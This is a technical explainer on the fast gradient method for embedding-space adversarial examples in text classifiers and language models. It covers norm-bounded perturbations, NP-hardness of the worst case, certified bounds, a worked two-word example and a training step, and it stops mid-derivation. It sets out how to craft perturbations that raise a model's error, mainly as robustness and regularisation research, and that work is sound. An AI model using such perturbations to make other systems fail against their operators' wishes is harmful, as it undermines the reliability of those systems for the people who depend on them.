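# The fast gradient method for embedding-space adversarial examples in neural text models

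## What is an adversarial example in embedding space?

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered slightly so that a machine learning model gets it wrong. The early ones were images. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) changed photographs so little that a viewer can hardly see the difference, but an image classifier labelled every altered picture in one of their figures an ostrich.

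Words are discrete, so they can't be changed by arbitrarily small amounts. But a neural text model first replaces each word, subword or character with an embedding, a vector of real numbers, and anyone with access to those numbers can shift them by as little as they like. An adversarial example in embedding space is a text whose embeddings someone has shifted to raise the model's error. The fast gradient method chooses the shift with little computation. It computes one gradient, then moves the embeddings a fixed distance in its direction. The method is mainly used in training, where the model has to get the shifted text right, usually along with the original.

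### From a text to a prediction

A tokeniser splits the text into units from a fixed vocabulary and gives each unit its index in that vocabulary. In an example from *Phase Transitions in Large Language Models and the O(N) Model* (2025), "Hello, world!" becomes three tokens with the indices 7592, 2088 and 999. These then become an array of three rows, one embedding per token.

The embeddings are usually stored in a matrix with one row for each vocabulary entry, and the model looks up the token's row (*Structural Self-Supervised Objectives for Transformers*, 2023). Training adjusts the numbers in this matrix along with the model's other parameters. The lookup is equivalent to representing the token as a one-hot vector, which is as long as the vocabulary and has a 1 at the token's position and 0 everywhere else, and multiplying that vector by the matrix.

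Joining a text's embeddings end to end gives a single vector s, the input sequence, with D numbers. D is large even for short texts. *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* (Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow, 2016) uses film reviews that average 239 words, with 256 numbers per word, so D is about 61,000. That paper introduced the method to text, and most of what follows comes from it.

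From here on, the model is a function from s to a set of probabilities. Two model designs matter here, and the older is the LSTM (long short-term memory network), a recurrent network that takes the embeddings one at a time and updates an internal state after each, so earlier words can affect how it handles later ones. A memory cell regulates how much of the earlier state is kept at each step. In the classifier that Miyato and colleagues used, the LSTM's final output passes through a small hidden layer and then a softmax, which turns scores into probabilities that sum to one. One of these is the probability that the review is positive.

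The newer design, the transformer, processes all positions in parallel. Each layer uses attention to compute a new vector for each position. This vector is a weighted sum of information from other positions (only earlier ones in a left-to-right language model), and the weights depend on how well the vectors match. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give the example of a chicken that didn't cross the road because "it" was too tired. The new vector for "it" draws mostly on "chicken" and "road", the two things "it" might refer to. A model stacks 12 to 96 or more of these layers, and a softmax at the end gives a probability for every possible next token.

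For the fast gradient method the difference between the two designs hardly matters. Both consist, from s onwards, of operations that one can differentiate.

### The loss and its gradient

The loss is a single number for how badly the model did on one example. For a classifier it is normally the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label y:

L(s, y; θ) = −log p(y | s; θ)

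where θ stands for all the model's parameters. If the model gives the right label a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.11; at 0.1 it is 2.3. In a language model y is the token that actually comes next, and the formula is the same.

Ordinary training uses backpropagation to compute the gradient of this loss with respect to the parameters θ, then moves them a small step in the opposite direction. Backpropagation can also compute the gradient with respect to the input, as Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) describe in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*. This gradient is a vector g with D entries, one for each number in s.

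Each entry of g is the rate at which the loss changes with the corresponding entry of s. If an entry of g equals 2, then raising the corresponding entry of s by 0.001, with everything else fixed, raises the loss by about 0.002. The vector g points in the direction in which the loss increases fastest from s, using Euclidean distance. These rates and this direction are calculated at s and may be different a short distance away.

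### What counts as a small change

A one-hot vector cannot be changed slightly and remain one-hot. Any two different words differ by 1 in two positions, whatever they mean, so "good" is exactly as far from "great" as it is from "bridge". Miyato and colleagues said they perturbed the embeddings instead because the set of one-hot vectors does not admit an infinitesimal perturbation. One could feed the model a vector with fractional entries, but multiplying it by the embedding table amounts to shifting the embedding anyway. An embedding can be changed by any small amount. If 0.001 is added to its third number, the network can still process the result in the same way, even though it no longer matches any row of the table.

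Write r for the perturbation, a vector of D numbers. The adversarial example is s + r, and it keeps the original label y. To demand that r be small one needs a way of measuring it, and two norms do most of the work here. The L2 norm is ordinary length:

‖r‖₂ = √(r₁² + r₂² + … + r_D²)

The max norm is the largest single change, ignoring sign:

‖r‖∞ = max |rᵢ|

For r = (0.3, −0.4), the L2 norm is 0.5 and the max norm is 0.4. The two can differ much more when there are many dimensions. Changing each of the 61,000 numbers that represent an average film review by 0.01 gives a max norm of 0.01 but an L2 norm of about 2.5. A limit on the max norm allows every number to change by the full amount at once, while a limit on the L2 norm restricts the total size of the perturbation, which may be spread across the whole text or concentrated in a few words.

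All perturbations whose norm is at most ε form the norm ball of radius ε. The worst of them, for the model as it currently stands, solves

max over ‖r‖ ≤ ε of L(s + r, y; θ)

and training against the worst case means solving

min over θ of E [ max over ‖r‖ ≤ ε of L(s + r, y; θ) ]

where E is the average over texts and their labels. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, call the two halves the inner maximisation and the outer minimisation. The inner half is an attack on a fixed model. The outer half is training. They trace problems of this shape to robust optimisation, a branch of mathematics that looks for solutions which stay good when the data are slightly wrong, and as far back as the statistician Abraham Wald.

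The worst perturbation r depends on the parameters θ, so it has to be recomputed after every parameter update. Finding it exactly is generally infeasible for a neural network. Shaham, Yamada and Negahban (2015), in *Understanding Adversarial Training*, therefore took one step in the input to increase the loss for every example in the batch, then one step in the parameters to decrease the loss at the perturbed inputs. This takes two forward and backward passes where ordinary training takes one, so they expected training to last about twice as long.

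Huang, Xu and colleagues (2015) showed in *Learning with a Strong Adversary* that, under mild conditions, the downhill step can ignore how r would change with θ. The gradient of the maximum with respect to the parameters equals the gradient of the loss at the maximising r, with that r held fixed. This result applies to the true maximiser and does not automatically extend to a one-step approximation, but in practice people rely on it there anyway. Miyato and colleagues, for example, treat the perturbation as a constant during the update, so no gradient flows back through its construction.

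Researchers also rarely minimise the worst-case loss alone. Shaham and colleagues do, and train only on perturbed data. Miyato and colleagues minimise the sum of the losses on the clean and perturbed text, which is a weaker requirement than the min-max formula.

### Where the method and its name come from

The search that Szegedy and colleagues used in 2013 was slow because each adversarial example required a series of optimisations. For a given image and a wrong label, they looked for the smallest perturbation, in the L2 norm, that would make the network assign that label while keeping every pixel in its valid range. They could not solve this problem exactly, so they used L-BFGS, a general-purpose iterative optimiser, to minimise a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and the loss for the wrong label. They then used a line search to find the smallest weight on size for which the resulting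 perturbation produced the wrong label.

They also trained a small network for handwritten digits on adversarial examples. Its test error fell below 1.2%, against 1.6% with weight decay alone and about 1.3% with dropout, two standard ways of preventing overfitting. The gain appeared only when they generated adversarial examples for the outputs of each layer and trained the layers above on them, and the examples for higher layers seemed more useful than those for the input. Perturbing an embedding also changes an internal representation, so the earliest adversarial training already used this kind of perturbation.

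Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, removed the cost. They replaced the loss by its linear approximation around the input and took the perturbation that is worst for the approximation under the max norm:

r = ε sign(g)

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" introduced the fast gradient sign method, which moves every pixel by ε, up or down according to the sign of its entry in the gradient. This takes only one backpropagation, which made it practical to generate fresh adversarial examples throughout training. The paper reported worse results from perturbing hidden layers than Szegedy and colleagues had. Networks with unbounded hidden activations developed very large ones, so a perturbation of fixed size had little effect, and the paper concluded that it was usually better to perturb the input. Embeddings can grow in the same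 way, so any method that perturbs them has to prevent this.

The L2 counterpart is

r = ε g/‖g‖₂

that is, the gradient itself, rescaled to length ε. It was in print before anyone applied it to text. Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015), in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*, derived one formula for a whole family of norms, with the sign method at one end and this version in the middle. Huang and colleagues listed the same solutions in the same month, and on handwritten digits they found the L2 version clearly more damaging than the sign version at equal L2 length. What Miyato and colleagues added in 2016 was the place to apply it: g became the gradient with respect to the joined word embeddings of a text. Their own formula carries a minus sign, because they differentiate the log-probability and not the loss, but the perturbation is the same.

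They called it the adversarial perturbation. The present name came from image research and seems to start with *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016), which presented a "fast gradient" approach, moving along the normalised gradient, alongside the "fast gradient sign" approach. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, also from November 2016, listed the same formula as "Fast grad. L2" and credited it to an earlier paper by Miyato on virtual adversarial training, a version of adversarial training that needs no labels and penalises changes in the model's output distribution. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017) used the full name, "fast gradient method (FGM)", for the L2 form.

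The meaning of "fast gradient method" has never quite settled. *Generating Adversarial Samples in Mini-Batches May Be Detrimental To Adversarial Robustness* (2023) uses it for the whole family and reserves "fast gradient sign method" for the max norm, so it is worth checking which norm a paper's experiments used. The image versions usually end by clipping pixels to their valid range. The text version omits this step because embeddings have no valid range.

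### Regularisation and defence

Adversarial training can serve as regularisation or as defence. Regularisation keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely, and is measured by the error rate on ordinary new examples. Defence keeps a model accurate when an opponent chooses the inputs, and is measured by the error rate under attack. Goodfellow and colleagues found that adversarial training brought some improvement in both. It reduced one digit classifier's error on ordinary test images from 0.94% to 0.84%, and reduced this kind of network's error on fast gradient sign examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Improving one does not always improve the other. Lyu and colleagues point to an earlier technique that seemed to make networks more robust but usually reduced their accuracy.

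Miyato and colleagues presented adversarial training only as a way to regularise their text classifier, not as a defence against attackers, for two reasons. A perturbed embedding corresponds to no word, so no one could type the input that the model has learned to withstand, and an attacker presumably has no access to the embedding layer. The first reason holds for any model that takes its input as text. The second holds for a classifier behind a web form, but not when the attacker has a copy of the model's weights and can feed it any vectors.

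The meaning of ε also depends on the purpose. Mądry and colleagues wanted a guarantee of security, so their set of allowed perturbations describes the attacker's power, and for images it should match what a person would fail to notice. In the text classifier, the norm ball does not describe an attacker, and Miyato and colleagues chose its radius like any other training setting, by trying values and keeping the one that gave the best results on held-out reviews.

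## Why can the worst perturbation not be computed exactly?

Finding the worst perturbation in a norm ball is intractable, meaning no known method does it for every network in a reasonable time. A computer can find it for a small enough network, but the time that exact methods need can grow exponentially with the size of the network. If each extra unit doubles the time, adding 35 units to a network that takes one second increases the time to about a thousand years.

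### Many peaks and many cases

The loss of a neural network is generally not concave in the perturbation r. It can have many separate peaks inside the ball, so when a search reaches one peak, another may still be higher. If the loss were concave, the search would be easy, because climbing from any starting point while staying inside the ball would lead to the highest loss.

The peaks are easiest to understand in networks made of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU computes max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of the unit's inputs plus a constant. If z is positive, the unit is on and outputs z. Otherwise it is off and outputs 0. Once the on/off state of every unit is fixed, the whole network is linear. *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples* (Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis, 2019) describes how each pattern of states holds in one flat-sided region of the input space.

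The problem is easy within one region. In a classifier with two classes, the loss rises with the score of the wrong class minus the score of the right one. No unit switches within a region, so this difference is linear in r, and standard optimisation methods quickly find its maximum over the part of the ball that lies in the region. The full problem is hard because there can be so many regions. A network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ patterns, which for 300 units is about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Many of these patterns never occur, but a solver has to work out which ones. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) report in *Reluplex* that splitting the problem into all these cases is practical only for very small networks.

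### What the hardness proofs cover

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, meaning in time that grows no faster than some power of the problem's size. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP.

Katz and colleagues stated that verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete. Verification means deciding whether any input within given linear limits leads to an output within given linear limits. Deciding whether a perturbation in this max-norm ball can make the network choose the wrong class is a problem of this kind, and computing the worst perturbation would immediately solve it.

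Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, found two gaps in the original proof. A component meant to force inputs to be 0 or 1 did not do so, and the argument for membership in NP did not account for how many digits a real-valued input might need. They repaired both parts and showed that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. Their short construction is directly relevant to the max norm.

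It starts from 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. There are n variables, each true or false, and a list of conditions. Each condition names three variables with a desired value for each, and at least one of the three must have its desired value. The question is whether some assignment meets every condition. Sälzer and Lange give the network one input xᵢ between 0 and 1 for each variable, and the output

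y = Σᵢ |xᵢ − ½| − Σⱼ max(0, 1 − tⱼ)

Here tⱼ is a sum over the three variables in condition j, with xᵢ for each that should be true and 1 − xᵢ for each that should be false. Each absolute value takes two ReLUs, since |z| = max(0, z) + max(0, −z). The first sum reaches its highest value, n/2, only when every input is 0 or 1. The second sum then subtracts 1 for every condition the assignment fails, so y can reach n/2 only if some assignment meets all the conditions. The allowed inputs form a max-norm ball of radius ½ around the point whose coordinates are all ½, so finding the highest output in a max-norm ball is NP-hard even for this simple kind of network. With more layers, the problem stays NP-hard when the weights and constants take only three values, one negative, one zero and one positive.

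The fast gradient method usually uses the L2 norm, so its perturbations lie in a ball rather than a box. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024) proved a hardness result that covers both shapes in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*. For a network with one hidden layer and one output, it is NP-hard to decide whether the output exceeds a threshold anywhere in a given set, for every set that contains an open set, as any L2 ball of positive radius does. They conclude that the difficulty comes from the ReLU layer, not the set of inputs. They also describe the case of one layer and one output as open before their paper, although Sälzer and Lange had in effect settled it for a box.

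Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017) point out in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* that finding the worst perturbation is NP-hard for deep ReLU networks. The fast methods used in adversarial training, whether they take one step or many, may therefore miss some bad perturbations.

### Max-Cut inside an L2 ball

The L2 case can also be worked out by hand. A graph is a set of points (vertices) with lines (edges) joining some of them. The Max-Cut problem, which is NP-hard, is to divide a graph's vertices into two groups with as many edges as possible between the groups.

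Give every edge an arbitrary direction, and let the perturbation r have one number per edge. For each vertex v, let a_v be the vector with +1 for every edge that leaves v, −1 for every edge that enters it, and 0 for all other edges. These vectors are the rows of the graph's signed incidence matrix. Now consider the network

f(r) = Σ_v |a_v · r|

which has one hidden layer with two ReLUs per vertex. If f is the score of the wrong class minus that of the right one, the worst perturbation is the r that maximises f.

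An absolute value |z| is the larger of z and −z. So f(r) is the largest value of Σ_v x_v (a_v · r) over all ways of setting each x_v to +1 or −1, and every such choice of signs divides the vertices into two groups. For a fixed choice, the sum is the dot product of r with the vector Σ_v x_v a_v. Its maximum over the ball of radius ε is therefore ε times the length of that vector. The vector's entry for an edge from u to v is x_u − x_v, which is 0 if the two ends are in the same group and 2 or −2 if they are not. Its length is then √(4 × number of edges cut), and

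max over ‖r‖₂ ≤ ε of f(r) = 2ε √(maximum cut)

A program that could compute this maximum for every network would solve Max-Cut: square the result and divide by 4ε².

For a triangle, the best division separates one vertex from the other two and cuts two edges, so the maximum is 2√2 ε, about 2.83ε. The perturbation that achieves it puts ε/√2 on each cut edge, directed away from the lone vertex, and 0 on the third edge. The lone vertex contributes 1.41ε to f, and the other two contribute 0.71ε each.

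A search can get stuck below the maximum even when the graph is a square. The maximum cut puts opposite corners together, which cuts all four edges and gives f = 4ε. Putting neighbouring corners together cuts only two edges and gives 2.83ε. At the perturbation r for this second division, none of the four sums a_v · r is zero, so no unit switches if r changes slightly. This makes f linear near r, and r already points along its gradient. Every small move within the ball therefore lowers f, and a search that started nearby would stop at r, with 71% of the maximum.

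The calculation rules out only an exact solution. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) point out in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* that a simple, fast method always finds at least half the maximum cut. Since f depends on the square root of the cut, the method guarantees at least 71% of the highest f for these networks.

### Approximate answers, smooth units and transformers

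For other networks, it is hard even to approximate the smallest adversarial distance, which is the length of the shortest perturbation that changes the classification. Weng and colleagues studied this distance under the L1 norm (the sum of the absolute changes). They proved that unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee a lower bound within a factor of (1 − o(1)) ln n of the distance, where n is the number of units and o(1) shrinks to zero as n grows. P = NP would mean that every problem in NP has a fast algorithm. For 10,000 units, ln n is about 9. The theorem doesn't cover the L2 norm or the problem of finding the highest loss at a fixed ε.

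*Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) gives a more recent result that is closer to the inner maximisation. It studies ReLU networks whose layers are at most four units wide and whose outputs lie between 0 and 1. Verifying these networks is NP-complete, so narrow layers don't remove the difficulty if the network can be deep. Approximating their worst output to within any fixed error below ¼ is also NP-hard. Both results hold even when the input set is a box.

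The recurrent part of an LSTM has no ReLUs. It uses the sigmoid and the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), smooth S-shaped functions with no on/off switch to enumerate. Bournez and colleagues proved that verification is also NP-complete for networks six units wide with sigmoid, tanh or GELU units (GELU is a smooth relative of ReLU common in transformers). They proved this for a version of the problem with a tolerance, in which the solver may answer either way in borderline cases. The proof covers ordinary layered networks, but an LSTM also multiplies signals together in its gates. With the gates held constant, an LSTM step is roughly a layer of tanh units, so it would be surprising if LSTMs were easier to verify, though the theorem does not rule that out.

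Smooth units do help when the perturbation is small enough. Sinha and colleagues replace the fixed ball by a penalty and maximise

L(s + r, y; θ) − (γ/2) ‖r‖₂²

If the gradient of the loss changes by at most a fixed amount per unit of distance, and γ is larger than that amount, the whole expression is concave in r and has one peak, which gradient ascent finds quickly. A large γ corresponds to small perturbations. How small they must be depends on how sharply the network's loss bends, and the loss of a deep network can bend very sharply. In a ReLU network, the gradient can jump where a unit switches, so its rate of change has no limit.

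The known results for transformers concern choosing words rather than shifting embeddings. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) asked whether any text makes a given transformer encoder accept. This is undecidable for a class of encoders whose attention goes entirely to the best-matching positions, so no algorithm answers it correctly in every case. It becomes NP-complete if the text's length is limited and the limit is written in unary, so that the problem's size grows with it. The shifting problem can still be hard because of the feed-forward layers inside a transformer. If the attention weights are set so that attention contributes nothing, only a stack of ReLU or GELU layers remains at each position, and the theorem of Froese and colleagues applies if these layers use ReLU and there are no normalisation layers. Bournez and colleagues say their proofs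 do not cover attention.

### What an exact answer costs

Katz and colleagues' solver, Reluplex, avoids most of the 2ⁿ cases by fixing a unit as on or off only when necessary. They used it on 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for drones, each with 300 ReLUs. Earlier dedicated tools had handled networks with 10 to 20 hidden units. According to Weng and colleagues, checking one of these 300-ReLU networks at a single data point can still take a few hours. The networks have only five inputs, whereas an average film review has about 61,000.

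Jordan and colleagues' method handles the L2 norm, which Reluplex does not. It starts in the linear region that contains the input and moves outward through neighbouring regions, nearest first, until it reaches a point where the predicted class changes. If stopped early, it still returns a distance within which the prediction does not change. Its worst-case running time is also poor.

Adversarial training would need to compute the exact worst perturbation again for every example at every step. *Certified Defenses Against Adversarial Examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) calls this infeasible because exact methods can take hours per example on networks with a few hundred hidden units. At one hour per example, a single pass over 10,000 texts would take about 14 months on one machine.

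### Bounds from below and from above

Any attack gives a lower bound on the worst loss, because it produces a particular r inside the ball and the maximum is at least as high as the loss at that r. An upper bound needs an argument, called a certificate, that covers every point in the ball.

In the triangle, putting the whole perturbation on one edge gives f = 2ε, so the maximum is at least 2ε. Each vector a_v has length √2, so each term |a_v · r| is at most √2 ε, and the sum of the three is at most 4.24ε. The true maximum is 2.83ε. The upper bound is loose because no perturbation can maximize all three terms at once.

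Weng and colleagues compute certificates for larger networks by bounding each ReLU between two straight lines. For example, if a unit's input z stays between −1 and 1 over the whole ball, then max(0, z) lies between z/2 and (z + 1)/2. Substituting such lines for every unit that might switch, layer by layer, gives linear bounds on the network's output, which are easy to maximise over a ball. On small networks, the method ran more than 10,000 times faster than Reluplex, and its certified safe distances were within a factor of two to three of the exact ones. It also handled image classifiers with more than 10,000 units in tens of seconds.

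Raghunathan and colleagues used a tighter relaxation for networks with one hidden layer, adapted from an approximation for Max-Cut. That approximation gives a cut of 2.25 instead of 2 for the triangle, and so an upper bound of 3ε. They could compute their bound quickly enough to use it in training. The resulting digit classifier misclassified 4.2% of clean images, and the bound guaranteed that no attack changing each pixel by at most 0.1 could raise this error rate above 35%.

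Certificates exist for text models too, but on a small scale. In *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) certified sentiment classifiers with one to six transformer layers, and TinyBERT, a compact four-layer model. They looked for the largest radius they could certify when perturbing the embedding of one word at a time, whereas the fast gradient method normally perturbs every word at once. The average time ranged from 0.06 seconds for the fastest method on a one-layer model to 973.5 seconds for the most precise method on six layers. On six layers, the most precise method certified radii up to 3.6 times as large as those from the earlier method, so the earlier radii were too small by at least that factor in those cases.

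Raghunathan and colleagues warn that adversarial training minimises a lower bound on the worst loss, so the optimiser can lower the measured loss either by making the model more robust or by moving to parameters where the attack misses the worst perturbation. If training minimises an upper bound instead, a loose estimate makes the loss look too high, and the optimiser tends to avoid such parameters. Using a lower bound is a serious risk for a defence, but less so for regularisation, which can succeed without finding the worst perturbation.

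### Hard networks and trained networks

NP-hardness describes the worst-case network. In the Max-Cut network, every unit switches exactly at r = 0, and Froese and colleagues place the switching points of their network in the same way. Any ball around r = 0, however small, therefore contains part of every linear region. Doubling r doubles f, so reducing ε does not make the problem easier.

In a trained ReLU network, the embeddings of an actual text are normally some distance from the nearest point where a unit switches. For an ε below that distance, the network is exactly linear throughout the ball. With two classes, the gradient then gives the worst perturbation exactly, as it does for logistic regression at any ε. As ε grows, more units can switch inside the ball. If only k of them can, there are at most 2ᵏ cases to check, however many units the network has. Sälzer and Lange use the same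 reasoning to show that verification takes polynomial time when the number of ReLUs is bounded.

Katz and colleagues found in practice that many ReLUs did not matter during a search, which cut the search space by a factor of ten or more. Bournez and colleagues say their worst-case analysis does not explain how solvers behave on trained networks, and they leave open how the difficulty depends on the number of units that can switch. So the proofs rule out a fast exact method that works for all networks, but they don't show that the worst perturbation is hard to find, or even to approximate with one gradient, for a particular trained text model at a small ε. That depends on how close to linear the model's loss is around real texts, which has to be measured.

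## How does one gradient stand in for the worst perturbation?

The fast gradient method treats the loss as if it were linear inside the norm ball, because for a linear function the worst perturbation has a simple formula. The linear function is the first-order Taylor expansion of the loss around the unperturbed text:

L(s + r, y; θ) ≈ L(s, y; θ) + g · r

Here g is the gradient at s, and g · r is the sum of the products gᵢrᵢ over all D entries. The first term does not depend on r, so the inner maximisation reduces to making g · r as large as possible while keeping ‖r‖ at or below ε.

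### Solving the linear problem

For the L2 norm, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives the answer. The dot product of two vectors is never more than the product of their lengths, so

g · r ≤ ‖g‖₂ ‖r‖₂ ≤ ε ‖g‖₂

The two sides of the first inequality are equal only if r points in the same direction as g, and those of the second only if r has the full length ε. One vector meets both conditions:

r = ε g/‖g‖₂

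The perturbation εg/‖g‖₂, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the embeddings, raises the linearised loss by ε‖g‖₂. The formula is undefined when g is zero, and *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (Finlay and Oberman, 2019) sets the direction to zero in that case.

Under the max norm, each entry of r can take any value between −ε and ε regardless of the others. The sum is then largest when every rᵢ has size ε and the same sign as gᵢ, which gives the fast gradient sign method. Under the L1 norm, the absolute values of the entries can add up to at most ε, and changing entry i by one unit raises the linearised loss by at most |gᵢ|. The sum is then largest when the whole change goes to the entry with the largest |gᵢ|. In an average film review, this would change one number out of about 61,000.

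| Norm that limits r | Worst r for the linearised loss | Rise in the linearised loss |
|---|---|---|
| L2 | ε g/‖g‖₂ | ε‖g‖₂ |
| Max | ε sign(g) | ε‖g‖₁ |
| L1 | ±ε in the entry where g is largest in size, 0 elsewhere | ε‖g‖∞ |

In each row, the rise is ε times a norm of g, but only for L2 is it the same norm that limits r. Mathematicians call the norm in the last column the dual norm. The family that Lyu and colleagues derived covers every p-norm with p above 1, with the L1 case as a limit:

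rᵢ = ε sign(gᵢ) (|gᵢ|/‖g‖_q)^(1/(p−1)), where 1/p + 1/q = 1

At p = 2 the exponent is 1, so each entry changes in proportion to its gradient. As p grows, the exponent approaches 0 and all the changes become equal in size. As p approaches 1, the exponent grows without limit and the change concentrates in the entry with the largest gradient in absolute value.

Lyu and colleagues preferred p = 2 partly because the max norm does not treat all directions alike. This is a reasonable argument for embeddings, whose individual coordinates usually have no meaning. If we rotated the whole embedding space and adjusted the model's first layer to compensate, the predictions would stay the same. The L2 perturbation would rotate with the embeddings, but the sign method would produce a different perturbation.

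The formula of Miyato and colleagues has a minus sign because it uses the gradient of the log-probability. *Robust Multilingual Part-of-Speech Tagging via Adversarial Training* (Yasunaga, Kasai and Radev, 2017) uses the gradient of the loss, so it needs no minus sign. Keeping the minus sign while using the gradient of the loss moves the embeddings in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, so the model trains on texts that have been made easier.

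### A two-word example

For example, if a text has two words with two-dimensional embeddings, s has four numbers. A logistic regression model computes a score z = w · s + b, called the logit, with weights w = (1, 2, 2, 4) and a constant b. It gives the positive label the probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The correct label is positive and the current logit is 1, so p is 0.731 and the loss is 0.313.

The gradient of the loss with respect to s is −(1 − p)w, or −0.269 times w. The length of w is √(1 + 4 + 4 + 16) = 5, so the length of g is 1.345. With ε = 0.5,

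r = −0.5 w/5 = (−0.1, −0.2, −0.2, −0.4)

The factor 1 − p has dropped out. A confident model has a very small gradient, but the perturbation still has length 0.5.

The logit changes by w · r = −2.5, from 1 to −1.5, so the probability of the correct label falls to 0.182 and the loss rises to 1.701. The linear estimate was 0.313 + 0.5 × 1.345 = 0.986, which misses about half of the rise. The estimate uses the starting slope throughout, where the loss rises by 0.27 for each unit the logit falls, but that rate reaches 0.82 by the end.

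The gradient's direction is still exactly right, because the loss depends on s only through the logit and rises whenever the logit falls. The worst perturbation is therefore the one that lowers w · s most. By Cauchy–Schwarz, no perturbation of length 0.5 can lower it by more than 2.5. Goodfellow and colleagues make the same point about the sign method under the max norm. Their logistic regression model told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%, and the sign perturbation with ε = 0.25 raised the error rate to 99%.

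A sign perturbation with the same L2 length changes each number by 0.25. It lowers the logit by 0.25 × (1 + 2 + 2 + 4) = 2.25, less than the gradient perturbation's 2.5, because it changes the first number as much as the last, even though the last has four times the effect on the logit. Putting the whole 0.5 on the last number lowers the logit by 2. If the limit were 0.25 on each number, the sign perturbation would be the best possible.

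The second word's embedding moves by 0.447 and the first word's by 0.224. The method computes one norm over the whole text, so the words share a single limit on the perturbation's total length, and each embedding moves in proportion to its gradient. Moving both embeddings equally, at the same total length, would lower the logit by 2.37. In a long review, the method can therefore change mainly a few words that strongly affect the prediction and leave the others almost unchanged.

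### One training step

With the formula in hand, a training step on one labelled text goes as follows.

1. Look up the embeddings, join them into s, and run the model forward to get the clean loss L(s, y; θ).
2. Run backpropagation down to the embeddings to get g.
3. Divide g by its length and multiply by ε to get r.
4. Run the model forward on s + r, with the same label, to get the adversarial loss L(s + r, y; θ).
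5. Backpropagate the adversarial loss to the parameters, add the gradient of the clean loss if the objective includes it, and update θ.

A program normally does this for a batch of texts at once, but each text has its own g and norm. Averaging the loss over the batch divides every gradient by the batch size, and the scaling in step 3 cancels that factor. The update also changes the embedding table, since s + r still depends on s.

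Miyato and colleagues applied dropout to the embeddings before computing the perturbation, which worked best in their tests. To limit computation on long texts, they generated perturbations for at most 400 words from each end; the longest film review had 2,506 words. The basic method has changed little since. *A Robust and Explainable Transformer-Based Framework for Phishing Email Detection* (2025) applies the same formula to the token embeddings of a transformer, with ε = 0.01.

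This takes two forward and two backward passes, about twice the work of ordinary training. Step 2 doesn't add a third backward pass, because a single pass through the clean text can compute the clean loss's gradients for both the embeddings and the parameters. The program has to keep both gradients, however. If it computes g first and later differentiates the sum of the two losses, it runs the backward pass through the clean text twice. The clean forward pass is easy to reuse, and the *adversarial loss* function in TensorFlow, a widely used machine learning library, accepts the clean loss as an input for this purpose.

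*Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) attributes all the extra computation in adversarial training to the search for the perturbation. It proposes to avoid this computation by using the pattern of active units to identify the directions that a network amplifies most, without differentiating with respect to the input.

### Why the update treats r as a constant

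In step 5, r is held constant, although it was computed from a gradient that depends on θ. Backpropagating through that computation would require second derivatives and would usually help little with the L2 method.

If r varied with θ, the parameter gradient of the adversarial loss would have an extra term, equal to the change in r multiplied by the gradient of the loss at s + r. Because r always has length ε, a small change in θ can only rotate it, which moves it at right angles to itself. The extra term is therefore zero if the gradient at s + r still points along r. This holds exactly in the two-word example, because every gradient is a multiple of w. In a deeper network, the extra term is small as long as the gradient's direction changes little between s and s + r.

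In the sign method, no gradient passes back through the perturbation, because the derivative of the sign function is zero wherever it exists. Goodfellow and colleagues note that training therefore cannot anticipate how the perturbation will change when the parameters do. They also tried perturbations without this limitation, such as adding the scaled gradient, but these had a much weaker regularising effect, perhaps because the adversarial examples were easier.

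The other justification is Danskin's theorem from 1967, a general version of the result that Huang and colleagues used. It allows r to be treated as fixed when one perturbation in the ball is worse than all others. Mądry and colleagues concluded that following the gradient at any worst perturbation would lower the worst-case loss, even when several perturbations tie for worst. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample in which following such a gradient raises the worst-case loss, however small the step.

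This can happen when two perturbations tie for worst. Suppose the loss is 1 + θ at one and 1 − θ at the other, where θ is a single parameter. They tie at θ = 0, and lowering θ from there reduces the first loss but raises the second. The worst-case loss is 1 + |θ|, so a step in either direction from θ = 0 raises it. Latorre and colleagues used the theorem to derive a descent direction that made image classifiers robust faster early in training. For networks with ReLUs and batch normalisation, however, the usual gradient still did better, which they could not explain.

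*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) notes that even multi-step attacks do not strictly meet the theorem's conditions, though training with them works well in practice. For a single-step attack, the argument from the turning gradient is more useful because it shows which quantity must be small.

### Adversarial training as a penalty on the gradient

Putting r back into the linearised loss gives

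L(s + r, y; θ) ≈ L(s, y; θ) + ε‖g‖₂

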